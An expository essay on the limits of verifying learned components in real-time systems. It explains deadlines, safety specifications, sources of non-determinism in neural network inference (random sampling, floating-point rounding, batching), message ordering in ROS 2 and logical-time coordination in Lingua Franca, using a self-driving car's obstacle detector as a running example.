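# The limits of verifying non-deterministic learned components in real-time systems

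## Real-time systems, learned components and the meaning of non-determinism

A real-time system is a computer system that has to deliver its answers by set times, and a correct answer that comes too late counts as a failure. Many such systems are hidden inside machines. Lee and Seshia (2017), in *Introduction to Embedded Systems*, note that the vast majority of computers in use are of this less visible kind, such as those that run a car's engine, brakes and airbag or command robots on a factory floor. A slow answer from ordinary software is merely less convenient, but according to a 2010 draft of the same textbook, the time a task takes may decide whether a machine that acts on the physical world functions correctly at all. Engineers call such machines cyber-physical systems.

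Cars, aircraft and robots increasingly contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a hand-written algorithm. A learned component may give different results, or the same result after different delays, on what looks like the same input. This is usually called non-determinism, but the term covers several different things, and what anyone can prove about the machine depends on which of them is present.

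### Deadlines, events and concurrent tasks

A deadline is the time by which a task must finish. Lee and Seshia call a deadline hard when it is a real physical constraint and missing it is an error, and soft when meeting it is better but missing it is not an error. An airbag has a hard deadline, while a dashboard map that redraws a little late has missed a soft one.

Much real-time software is event-driven, meaning that pieces of code run when a message arrives, a timer expires or a sensor sends a signal. It is also concurrent, meaning that several tasks are in progress at once, whether they take turns on one processor or run simultaneously on several. Concurrency is hard to avoid because physical processes don't pause for the software. A vehicle's wheels, for example, keep turning while its camera takes a picture. An interleaving is one possible order in which the steps of concurrent tasks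 take place, and a program can have very many of them. Programmers sometimes unintentionally write software whose results depend on which interleaving occurs.

### A car with a learned obstacle detector

In a simple example, a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) along a straight road, and its camera delivers 10 frames a second. A learned obstacle detector, a neural network trained on road images, takes each frame and returns a list of objects with their estimated positions. A planner, written in conventional code, turns the list into a target speed. A brake controller brings the car to that speed and can slow it at 6 m/s². This arrangement fits a proposal by Edward Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in *Certainty or Intelligence* (2024) to treat learned perception as one more sensor, since engineers are used to noisy sensors.

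From 15 m/s the car needs 15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 18.75 m to stop, and 2.5 seconds. It covers another 1.5 m in the interval between two frames. If τ stands for the whole delay between the moment an obstacle comes into view and the moment the brakes take hold, the car needs

D = 15τ + 18.75 metres.

An obstacle that comes into view at 30 m therefore leaves a total of 0.75 seconds for the wait for the next frame, the detector, the planner, the messages between them and the response of the brakes. This is a hard deadline set by physics. If the detector identifies the obstacle perfectly but the brakes take hold only after a full second, the car has 15 m left and hits the obstacle at about 6.7 m/s.

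### Specifications, safety properties and two ways of checking them

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Lee and Seshia paraphrase an older remark on why engineers need one: "A design without specifications cannot be right or wrong, it can only be surprising!" For the car, the central requirement is that it never hits a stationary obstacle. Let d be the gap between the front bumper and the nearest stationary obstacle in the car's path. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system behaves over time, the requirement is

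G (d > 0),

where G, short for "globally", means "at every moment of the run".

"The car never collides with an obstacle" is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. If the car violates it, a recording of finite length can show the violation, because nothing the car does after the collision can undo it. "The car eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property, and no finite recording can refute it, since the car might still arrive later. Adding a time limit turns a liveness property into a safety property. "The brakes take hold within 0.75 seconds of an obstacle coming into view" is therefore a safety property, and deadlines can be analyzed in the same way as collisions.

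No car could satisfy the requirement as it stands. If a bend hides a stalled van until it is 10 m away, a car that starts braking the instant the van appears still hits it at about 10 m/s. The specification needs a condition, for instance that every stationary obstacle is visible from at least 30 m. Changes to the software cannot make that condition true, because it depends on the roads and the weather.

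An engineer can test the requirement by running the system on chosen cases and observing the results. Verification means establishing, by proof or exhaustive checking, that the system or a model of it meets the specification in every case. A single test run that ends in a collision is enough to refute the safety property, but showing that the property holds requires an argument that covers all possible runs.

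A computer can check every case of a small system. Lee and Seshia describe a traffic-light controller with four modes and a counter that takes 61 values, which gives 244 combinations, of which the controller can reach 189. If one frame from the car's camera has a million grey pixels with 256 levels each, there are about 10 to the power of 2.4 million possible frames. That is too many to enumerate, so a proof about the detector has to cover whole sets of images at once. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) states that formal verification gives mathematical certainty for all cases within a given model, but that its guarantees are only as good as that model. Lee likewise argues that theorem provers and model checkers provide confidence in a model, never in a system.

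### Four things called non-determinism

*Modeling Time in Computing* (2008) calls a system deterministic if its current state and input uniquely determine its next state, and nondeterministic if the same state and input can lead to different next states. Engineers often make a model nondeterministic on purpose. Lee and Seshia model the pedestrians at a crossing with a machine that, at each step, either produces a pedestrian or does not. The model doesn't specify how likely either is, and it allows a run in which no pedestrian ever arrives. The designer therefore doesn't need a theory of pedestrian flow, and a proof that holds for every allowed run holds for any real crowd that the model covers. *Safety-Guarantee Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2010) treats the nondeterministic choices as an opponent's moves in a game that the controller must win whatever the opponent plays.

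Such a model of the detector might let it either report or miss an obstacle on each frame. Under this model the car is unsafe, because the detector could miss every frame. If the engineers can justify a tighter model that allows at most three misses in a row, they can calculate the worst case. The car waits up to 0.1 seconds for the first frame and loses another 0.3 seconds to the misses, which leaves 0.35 seconds for computing and for the brakes.

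**Random choice with known probabilities.** A stochastic model assigns a probability to each outcome, and Lee and Seshia strictly distinguish it from a nondeterministic model. Suppose the detector misses an obstacle on 1 frame in 100, independently each time. It will then miss four given frames in a row with probability 1 in 100 million. Such a model supports a claim about the risk of a miss, but it can't show that a miss will never happen. The result also depends heavily on independence. Low sun that blinds the camera for half a second can spoil five consecutive frames together, and multiplying the probabilities then gives a figure that is far too low.

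**Dependence on hidden conditions.** The result can also depend on something outside the stated inputs. The detector might process a frame in 40 milliseconds on a quiet processor but need 120 for the same frame when other tasks compete for the processor. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the same difficulty in software agents built on language models. Other requests that a server processes in the same batch can slightly alter the language model's output probabilities, and the user sees none of this. An engineer who cannot observe a hidden condition can still include it in the model of the system as an open choice, which is how designers have long handled unknown communication delays, according to *Nondeterminism and Probability*. This approach is pessimistic but sound, meaning that it never declares a system safe when the system violates its requirements, provided that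 the choices in the model include everything the hardware actually does.

A function that always returns the same output for the same input can still look random, because a tiny change in the input may change the output completely. Poincaré found systems of differential equations with this sensitivity to their starting conditions, and *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) gives the weather as the familiar large-scale example. The philosopher Patrick Suppes made the difference between determinism and predictability a main theme of *The Transcendental Character of Determinism*, using the motion of three bodies under gravity as his example. A detector can likewise report a parked van in one frame and miss it in the next, when only a few pixel values have changed.

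Replaying a saved frame helps to distinguish a failure caused by the frame itself from one caused by processor load. If the frame was the cause and the detector is a fixed function, the failure will recur on every replay. If processor load was the cause, the replay may well pass on a lightly loaded test bench. The distinction is much harder to see on the road, because camera noise makes it very unlikely that exactly the same frame occurs twice.

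### Lee's argument that determinism belongs to models

Lee (2021) argues in *Determinism* that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems, so the question of whether the detector is deterministic has no answer until someone chooses a model of it. Whether a model is deterministic depends on what the modeller counts as its inputs and its behaviour. Defining the behaviour also requires defining an observer, which means deciding what somebody watching the system can record.

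Whether the car's detector is deterministic depends on what counts as its input and its behaviour. If the input is the frame, the behaviour is the list of objects, and the network's arithmetic comes out the same on every run, the detector is deterministic. If the behaviour also includes the time at which the list reaches the planner, the same detector on the same chip is nondeterministic, because the frame alone does not determine that time. It may be deterministic again if the inputs also include the processor's complete internal state and the timing of every other task. Similarly, Hydari and Iqbal show that a language model's randomly sampled output is a fixed function of its inputs once those include the state of the random-number generator, the model's weights, its context, the sampling procedure and the numerical environment.

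Measurement cannot always settle whether a physical system is deterministic or stochastic. *The Noninvariance of Deterministic Causal Models* discusses a ball on a billiard table with a convex obstacle in the middle. Because instruments have finite accuracy, a deterministic model and a stochastic model of the ball fit the observations equally well. Lee adds that even Newtonian physics allows nondeterminism, and that no set of models rich enough to include Newton's laws can avoid it entirely.

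A long enough list of inputs might turn almost anything into a function, but a model also has to be useful, and Lee emphasises this requirement. A model that takes the full contents of the processor's memory caches as an input may well be deterministic, but nobody in a moving car can supply that input or use it to make predictions. Lee credits the Viennese computer scientist Hermann Kopetz with the broader principle that timeliness and reliability, like determinism, are properties of models. A claim that the detector always meets its deadline is therefore a claim about a model of the processor, and it fails if the processor departs from the model.

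### What a full guarantee would have to cover

For the car, a full guarantee at the level of the model has this form:

for every input i, every internal choice c, every order of events o and every timing t: run(i, c, o, t) satisfies G (d > 0).

The inputs are all the sequences of frames that can occur on a road where obstacles are visible from 30 m. Internal choices include any random draws and any differences in rounding inside the network. The orders are the possible interleavings of the camera, detector, planner and brake controller, and the timings are all the durations that each step can take. A proof that omits any of these four does not cover every run. In the earlier example, the perfect detector was right about every image, but the car hit the obstacle because braking began after a full second.

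Even a complete proof of this kind would concern the model. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, separate an abstract guarantee, which holds of a model and the data behind it, from an operational guarantee, which holds of a real machine in its real surroundings. Assumptions connect the two:

abstract guarantee + true assumptions ⇒ operational guarantee.

One such assumption is that camera data from the road follows the same distribution as the data engineers used to train and calibrate the system. If this is false, the proof is still valid but no longer supports any conclusion about the car.

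Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance (methods that check or correct a system while it runs) and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Safety was the most common guarantee. Assumptions about sensing and perception were frequently underspecified, and assumptions about neural components were rarely explicit. The survey excluded real-time scheduling, so it is a weaker guide to how well engineers state their assumptions about timing. In the car, the claim that the detector never misses an obstacle for more than three frames in a row is an assumption about a neural component. Someone would have to check whether it is true, because the 0.35 seconds left for computing and braking depend on it.

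## Why the same network can give different answers to the same input

A trained neural network multiplies the numbers in its input by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the totals through simple functions and repeats this over many layers. Nothing in this arithmetic is random, but the same frame can still produce different lists of objects. The causes range from random draws that programmers add on purpose to rounding errors in the last digit of a sum. Researchers have measured these effects mostly in large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

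### Random draws

A language model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ (sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j).

The software around the model then usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread. At temperature zero the software always takes the token with the highest score, which engineers call greedy decoding.

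The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that gives the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. But Hydari and Iqbal point out that the seed usually has no effect on how a commercial service runs the model, so answers can vary even when every draw is the same.

The car's obstacle detector compares each object's score with a threshold instead of drawing an output at random, so it is closer to greedy decoding. The causes of varying output that matter for the car are therefore the ones that remain at temperature zero.

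### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractions in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Nearly every addition has to round its result to fit. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, illustrates this with a decimal format that keeps three significant digits. In that format, 1230 + 23.4 gives 1250 because the exact sum, 1253.4, has to be rounded to three digits.

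The rounding makes the total depend on the order of addition. In the same three-digit format, 1230, 4 and 4 have two possible totals:

(1230 + 4) + 4 → 1230 + 4 → 1230

1230 + (4 + 4) → 1230 + 8 → 1240

The exact total is 1238. In the first line, each 4 is too small to change the third digit, so rounding removes both. In the second line, the 4s are added together first, and their sum is large enough to change the third digit. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the grouping of the numbers can change the result.

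The same thing happens in BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is 1.0078125. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078125, so the total rounds up to 1.0078125. If the 1 is added earlier, each small number is lost to rounding and the total stays at 1. FP32, a 32-bit format, gives the same total for both orders. But order still changes the FP32 result for another of the paper's sums, 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2, so extra digits make the discrepancy smaller and rarer without removing it.

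### Kernels and batch size

A single output of a network layer can be the sum of thousands of products. A graphics processor (GPU) uses small programs called kernels to divide this work among many cores, and how a kernel divides the work determines the order in which the products are added.

The GPU kernels that a language model uses to produce text normally don't add results in order of arrival, though some GPU programs do. Yet a common explanation for varying answers is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds their results as they arrive. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to thread scheduling, and Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) give a similar account in *Beyond Reproducibility*. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this explanation with a test in which the same GPU multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times and the results agreed to the last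 bit.

The Lab traces the variation to batching instead. A server groups requests from several users into a batch. If the batch is large, the kernel can give each core whole sums. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and adds up the partial sums at the end. For example, one core might add 1,000 products from first to last, or four cores might add 250 each. The two methods round at different points, so their totals can differ. A kernel is batch-invariant if the result for each request is the same whatever the size of the batch, and most kernels are not. On this account, the server as a whole is deterministic, but one user's answers vary because they depend on other users' requests, which that user cannot see.

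To measure the effect, the Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large language model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the Lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout, which is good evidence that batching had caused the differences.

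*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) includes a control that supports the Lab's account. The researchers ran every text alone twice before running it in a batch, and in valid experiments the two solo runs always led to the same choice.

Studies disagree about which batch sizes cause the most variation. Yuan and colleagues found more variation in small batches, Fu and colleagues found more in large ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64. This may be partly because the effect depends on the exact dimensions of the input. In one small model on an NVIDIA L4 GPU, batching altered the scores at about 54% of steps when texts were 384 tokens long and the batch held 8 or 16 of them, but at none when it held 32. At 512 tokens, batching altered no scores at any batch size tested, so a test using only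 that length would have missed the effect.

### Different processors and new versions

A different chip may have a different number of cores and different kernels, so it may consistently add numbers in a different order. Yuan and colleagues measured this with four language models of 7 to 8 billion weights. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two types of NVIDIA GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32.

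DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, was the least stable model. On the 30 competition problems of the AIME'24 mathematics test, its accuracy had a standard deviation across the configurations of 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 (a 16-bit format with more digits than BF16) and zero in FP32. The BF16 figure is large partly because one problem is worth 3.3 points on so short a test. On MATH500, a larger set of problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points, but the text of more than 90% of the answers still diverged at some point, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

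Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran the same operation under Metal, Apple's software for programming its GPUs, and the output was identical to the last bit at the dimensions where NVIDIA's software had produced changes. They conclude that for this kind of operation, batch invariance depends on how engineers write the kernels.

An update can also change the answers. A new version of the numerical library may bring new kernels, which has the same effect as a new chip. New weights can change the answers much more, because they define a different function, whose answers can differ from the old ones by any amount even in perfect arithmetic. If a manufacturer retrains the car's detector to recognise trailers better, the scores for vans may also change, so test results recorded with the old weights may not apply to the retrained detector.

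### From the last digit to a different answer

Most rounding differences have no visible effect. They matter when two options are nearly equal. With only two options, the softmax reduces to

p₁ = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂))),

so the probability depends only on the gap between the scores. If the gap is zero, each option has a probability of 50%, and widening the gap by 0.1 raises the first to 52.5%. If the first option already has 99%, the same change raises it to only 99.1%. Fu and colleagues found this pattern in four models on three NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei Ascend 910, using BF16 and 50 runs per setting. The scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities varied noticeably only between about 0.1 and 0.9.

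Let g be the gap between the two highest scores when the model runs alone, and δ the change in that gap when it runs in a batch. The choice flips if

g + δ < 0.

If the top option leads the second by 0.03 and batching changes that gap by −0.05, the second option wins. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty checked 32,640 choices by Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, in FP16. Switching from a single input to a batch of 32 flipped 62 of them. All 62 had gaps below 0.05, although only about 4% of the choices were that close. When they compared number formats on a single type of GPU, they counted 320 flips in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

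Yuan and colleagues show a model choosing different words in two BF16 runs on the same question. In one run, it gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead.

Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one. After a flip, the two runs have different inputs, so their answers can diverge even without further rounding differences. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this happens in *LLM-42*. They ran 350 requests one at a time through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, then repeated them on a server batching six new requests a second. The two versions of an answer typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no further stretch of text in common.

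A detector's output can change in the same way. Suppose the detector computes a score in BF16 and reports an object when the score is at least 0.5. The nearest BF16 number below 0.5 is about 0.498. If one order of addition gives 0.5 and another gives 0.498, the detector reports the van only with the first order. With the second, the planner receives an empty list, and the car travels another 1.5 m before the next frame.

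The difference then affects how the car moves. If the car brakes one frame later, it is in a different place from then on, so its camera takes different pictures. Recovering from an error is easier than in text, because a detector that handles each frame separately can detect the van in the next frame, a tenth of a second later. But if rounding adds a fourth missed detection to the three that the car's time budget allows, the time left for computing and braking falls from 0.35 to 0.25 seconds.

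### How much of this applies to a car

All of these measurements concern language models, and Yuan and colleagues caution that their results may not fully generalise to other architectures or kinds of data. We cannot use the flip rates to estimate how often a vision network on a car's processor would change its answer.

On servers, answers vary mainly because other users' requests change the batch. That cause may be absent from the car, where the detector can process one frame at a time and every frame has the same dimensions. Both Thinking Machines Lab and Gond and colleagues report that the usual kernels add numbers in the same order for inputs of the same shape. If that also holds for the vision network's kernels, the same frame, weights, chip and software should give exactly the same scores on every run. Engineers would have to check that no kernel adds results in the order they arrive,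 and that the software never switches kernels, as it might if it timed several at start-up and kept the fastest. Converting the network to integer arithmetic would remove the dependence on order, provided that no total grows too large for its storage.

Differences between machines are harder to avoid. A developer may test the detector on a data-centre GPU in batches of 32, while the car runs the same weights on another chip one frame at a time. The scores from the two chips can differ in the last digits, so a van whose score is near the detection threshold may be detected in testing but missed in the car. If the two disagreed on 1 frame in 10,000, a car that processes 10 frames a second would reach such a frame about every 17 minutes. Replaying a saved frame therefore reliably reproduces a failure only if the replay uses the same chip, software and batch size as the car.

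### Remedies and their cost

The most direct remedy is to fix the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that divide a long sum into pieces of a fixed size, regardless of the batch. For example, the kernels always split a sum of 1,000 elements into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, even when a different division would keep more cores busy. Generating 1,000 short answers with an 8-billion-weight model took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

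LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program that runs language models on servers. The mode slowed inference by an average of 34.35%. It also derives the random draws from a seed supplied with each request, so answers are repeatable even above temperature zero. LMSYS still recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

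Higher precision is simpler to adopt but gives a weaker result. According to Yuan and colleagues, FP32 takes twice the memory and running time of BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. Up to 3.4% of answers still diverged. This may be acceptable for comparing two models' test scores, but it doesn't support a claim that the output is always the same.

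LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues built on SGLang, lets the differences occur and then repairs them. The server first generates a short run of tokens with its fastest kernels and holds them back. It then recomputes the run in one pass of fixed size, so that the kernels always add in the same order. If the two versions agree, the server releases the tokens. Otherwise, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the recomputed token at that point and discards the rest. It also replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the check, because small errors in the stored results could cause a mismatch later.

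LLM-42 loses little speed when few requests need repeatable answers. With 11 requests running, one of which needed a repeatable answer, it produced 911 tokens a second, compared with 931 in the ordinary mode and about 415 in SGLang's deterministic mode, which slows every request in the batch. When all requests needed repeatable answers, LLM-42 recomputed up to 11% of the tokens, and in one of eight workloads it was 6% slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

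These percentages come from servers, but they give a rough idea of how much delay the car could tolerate. If the detector needs 40 milliseconds a frame, a 34% slowdown adds about 14 milliseconds, and doubling the time adds 40. Either would fit within the 0.35 seconds left for computing and braking, as long as the brakes respond quickly. A scheme like LLM-42 is less suitable because it takes longer whenever it finds a mismatch, and a system with a hard deadline has to allow for the slowest case.

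### Repeatable answers and correct answers

Determinism makes a detector much easier to test. One run per frame is enough, because a second run would give the same result. An engineer can replay a failure, change one thing and see whether the failure goes away. If two versions of the software give different results on the same frame, the difference must come from the software and not from chance.

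A repeatable detector always gives the same answer for the same frame, but it is correct only if that answer matches what is on the road. A detector that returns an empty list for every frame is perfectly repeatable, yet a car relying on it would drive into a van in its path. In one respect, a repeatable mistake can be worse than an intermittent one, because every car with the same chip and software will make it on the same frame.

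Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's remedy made models more consistent but slightly less accurate at mathematics. They trained the models to widen the gap between their two highest token scores, whichever token scored higher. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this training cut flips by 35% and reduced the share of answers affected by batching from 53.8% to 38.1%. It also lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

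Even a deterministic network can give different answers to nearly identical inputs. Suppose the detector gives a parked van a score of 0.503, just above the threshold of 0.5. In the next frame one pixel is two grey levels brighter, and each level lowers the score by 0.002. The score falls to 0.499, and the van disappears from the list. Both results are repeatable. Exact arithmetic or a fixed order of addition would not bring the van back, because the drop in score is part of the function the network learned.

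Testing all of a frame's neighbours isn't practical either. A frame with a million pixels and 256 grey levels has 255 million neighbours that differ from it in exactly one pixel. At 40 milliseconds each, testing them all would take about 118 days. Testing all those that differ in exactly two pixels would take about 41 million years.

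## How the order of events changes what the system does

Even if the detector always returns the same list for the same frame, the car can behave differently on two runs of the same drive, because its behaviour also depends on when each list reaches the planner. Suppose the planner runs every 100 ms, at 50, 150 and 250 ms, and the first frame that shows a stalled van arrives at 100 ms. If the detector takes 40 ms, its list arrives at 140 ms and the planner orders braking at 150 ms. If the detector takes 60 ms, its list arrives at 160 ms and the planner doesn't order braking until its next run at 250 ms. The extra 20 ms of computing delays braking by 100 ms, during which the car travels 1.5 m.

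*One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which the detector's running time determines whether the planner uses the second camera image or the third. If the command computed from the second image causes a fault, it may not recur when a developer repeats the test.

### Topics, callbacks and executors in ROS 2

Many robots and automated vehicles use ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), middleware that carries messages between the parts of an application, which are called nodes. A node publishes messages on a named channel called a topic, and every node that subscribes to the topic receives them. The publisher needs no information about its subscribers, so engineers can add or replace one node without rewriting the others.

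The code in a node consists mainly of callbacks, functions that run in response to an event. A timer callback runs periodically, and a subscription callback runs when a message arrives. The car's planner might have a subscription callback that stores the latest list from the detector and a timer callback that computes a target speed from whatever list is stored.

A program called an executor decides when each callback runs. The single-threaded executor repeatedly collects the callbacks that are ready and runs them one after another. According to *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026), it traditionally runs timers first, then subscriptions, then services, and runs callbacks of the same type in the order the program created them. *A first look at ROS 2 applications written in asynchronous Rust* (2025) reports that the order within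 a type is no longer predictable in the Jazzy version of ROS 2. Even a fixed priority order would not determine the behaviour, because which callbacks are ready still depends on when the messages arrived.

In ROS 2, a subscriber receives messages from one publisher on one topic in the order they were sent. ROS 2 does not guarantee order across topics, so a message on one topic can arrive before an earlier message on another.

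### How many orders there are

If n activities each take k steps, and the steps of each activity keep their own order, the number of interleavings is

(nk)! ÷ (k!)ⁿ.

If n activities have k steps each, there are (nk)! ways to arrange all the steps. For each activity, only one in k! of these arrangements has its steps in the right order, so the number of valid arrangements, called interleavings, is (nk)! ÷ (k!)ⁿ. The documentation of ESBMC, a program that checks concurrent software, gives the more general formula for activities of different lengths. Three activities of five steps have 15! ÷ (5!)³ = 756,756 interleavings, and adding a fourth raises the number to about 11.7 billion. At one test a second, testing every interleaving would take almost nine days for three activities and about 370 years for four.

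Many of these orders have the same effect, since it rarely matters which of two unrelated steps comes first. ESBMC exploits this and also limits how often the program may switch between threads. Musuvathi and Qadeer argue for such systematic searches in *Iterative Context Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs* because ordinary testing often misses subtle concurrency errors, which then appear late in development or after release.

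### Gear and velocity in Autoware.Auto

Four messages were enough to cause a problem in Autoware.Auto, an open-source self-driving program built on ROS 2 (Bateni, Lohstroh and colleagues, *Xronos*, 2022). The node that connects the program to a simulated vehicle reports the gear on one topic and the velocity on another. A second node, the behaviour planner, stores each gear report and computes a new path using the stored gear when a velocity arrives.

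In the test, the vehicle node sends "drive", a positive velocity, "reverse" and a negative velocity, in that order. Each topic keeps its two messages in order, so the four messages can arrive in 4! ÷ (2!)² = 6 orders.

| Order of arrival | Gear in store when the positive velocity arrives | Gear in store when the negative velocity arrives |
|---|---|---|
| drive, positive, reverse, negative | drive | reverse |
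| drive, positive, negative, reverse | drive | drive |
| drive, reverse, positive, negative | reverse | reverse |
| positive, drive, reverse, negative | earlier gear | reverse |
| positive, drive, negative, reverse | earlier gear | drive |
| positive, negative, drive, reverse | earlier gear | earlier gear |

Only the first order matches what the vehicle did. Bateni and colleagues concentrate on the second, in which the planner receives a negative velocity while the stored gear is still "drive". The fifth order leads to the same mismatch. A car that rolls backwards in a forward gear may have a real fault, so a developer has to decide how the planner should handle this combination. If the planner treats it as an error, tests will occasionally fail when nothing is wrong with the vehicle, but if it ignores the combination, the software will also miss the real fault.

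The researchers ran each test 300,000 times on a desktop PC, repeating the four messages at rates typical of real sensors. Without extra load, a test for the dangerous combination passed 99.8% of the time. When they repeated the sequence at intervals shorter than a millisecond, the error rate rose about a hundredfold. ROS 2 also dropped some messages, though the correct order remained the most common.

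A fault that appears in 0.2% of runs is easy to miss. If the runs are independent, the probability that it escapes 100 of them is

0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82.

At a fault rate of 0.2% per run, a developer would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, since 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. At the same rate, a car that shifted from drive to reverse ten times a day would have the fault about every 50 days. The rate comes from one PC with one version of ROS 2, and the hundredfold increase under load suggests that 1,500 clean runs on a quiet test bench are weak evidence about a busy computer in a car.

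Autoware.Auto had a related problem with data that reached one node by two routes. The behaviour planner took about 75 ms to compute a path from a velocity report, while new reports came 30 times a second. The controller that follows the path therefore always had a newer velocity report than the one used to compute the path. It could correct for this because velocity changes little in so short a time, but no such correction works for a gear, which changes all at once. To back into a parking space, the planner sent a stop command to the controller and a reverse command to the vehicle node. The developers had to write complicated extra logic to prevent the gear from changing before the car had stopped. Bateni and colleagues argue that the communication layer should enforce the order instead.

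### Logical time in Lingua Franca

Lingua Franca is an open-source coordination language. Engineers write the components' code in a conventional language such as C or Python and use Lingua Franca to specify how the components connect and what triggers them. Each component, called a reactor, has input and output ports, a private state, and reactions, which are pieces of code that run when an event occurs.

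Every event carries a tag, which consists of a timestamp and a counter that separates events with the same timestamp. The tags define logical time, and each reactor has to process events in the order of their tags, whatever order they arrive in. Suppose the vehicle node tags its four messages 0, 10, 20 and 30 ms, and the last one overtakes the third:

1. The planner processes "drive" at tag 0 and the positive velocity at tag 10.
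2. The negative velocity arrives with tag 30. The runtime, the software that runs the reactors, holds it back because a message with an earlier tag may still be on its way.
3. "Reverse" arrives with tag 20, and the planner stores it.
4. The runtime releases the negative velocity, and the planner pairs it with "reverse".

If two messages have the same tag, the planner runs its reactions in the order in which the programmer listed them.

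The runtime also needs a rule for when it can stop waiting. Under centralized coordination, each component reports its progress to a coordinator program, which lets the planner advance to tag 30 ms only when no other component can still send it a message with an earlier tag. Under decentralized coordination, the planner processes an event with timestamp t once its own clock reads at least t + S, where the offset S covers the longest expected computing and communication delays plus the largest expected difference between clocks. With S = 5 ms, the planner processes the event tagged 30 ms when its clock reads 35 ms. A message with an earlier tag that arrives after that is "tardy", and the runtime calls a fault handler instead of processing it out of order.

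Bateni and colleagues rewrote Autoware.Auto for this scheme and repeated the gear test. Centralized coordination produced no errors in 300,000 runs, but it made the path from sensor to command much slower. Decentralized coordination with an offset of 5 ms added less delay and also produced no errors as long as the sequence repeated no faster than once a millisecond. When the sequence repeated faster than that, errors appeared, but the runtime detected them. At intervals of 100 microseconds or less, removing the errors required an offset of several seconds, which would be useless in a moving car. However, no sensor in this application sends data that fast.

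### Running existing ROS 2 programs under logical time

Rewriting a large ROS 2 program in Lingua Franca by hand is slow. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (Teper, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automates the conversion and leaves the original code unchanged. The tool finds the nodes, callbacks, timers and topics in the source code and generates a Lingua Franca program with the same structure, in which each node becomes a reactor and each callback a reaction. The data still travels through ROS 2, while small extra events in Lingua Franca determine when each callback runs.

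The tool can convert timers with a fixed period, topics with one publisher and any number of subscribers, and requests to other nodes that don't block the sender while it waits for the reply. Teper and colleagues exclude three features:

- topics with several publishers, because the order of their messages depends on scheduling and network delays
- callbacks that block until another node replies, because they can stop logical time from advancing
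- systems whose structure changes while they run, because a Lingua Franca program of this kind has a fixed structure

If the tool finds such a feature, it reports its location and does not generate a program. The first exclusion may be specific to this conversion, since Huang and colleagues' scheme accepts messages from several nodes on one topic. That scheme orders simultaneous arrivals by a fixed numbering of the nodes, but it doesn't yet support several publishers inside a single node.

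Teper and colleagues tested their tool on the Autoware reference system, a benchmark of 24 nodes that imitates the structure of the driving software but replaces the real computation with simple arithmetic. They ran the benchmark 20 times for 60 seconds each. In ordinary ROS 2, they compared 15 pairs of callbacks in the planning node. For 12 of the pairs, how often one callback ran before the other varied by more than ten percentage points between runs. Under Lingua Franca, each pair ran in the same order every time.

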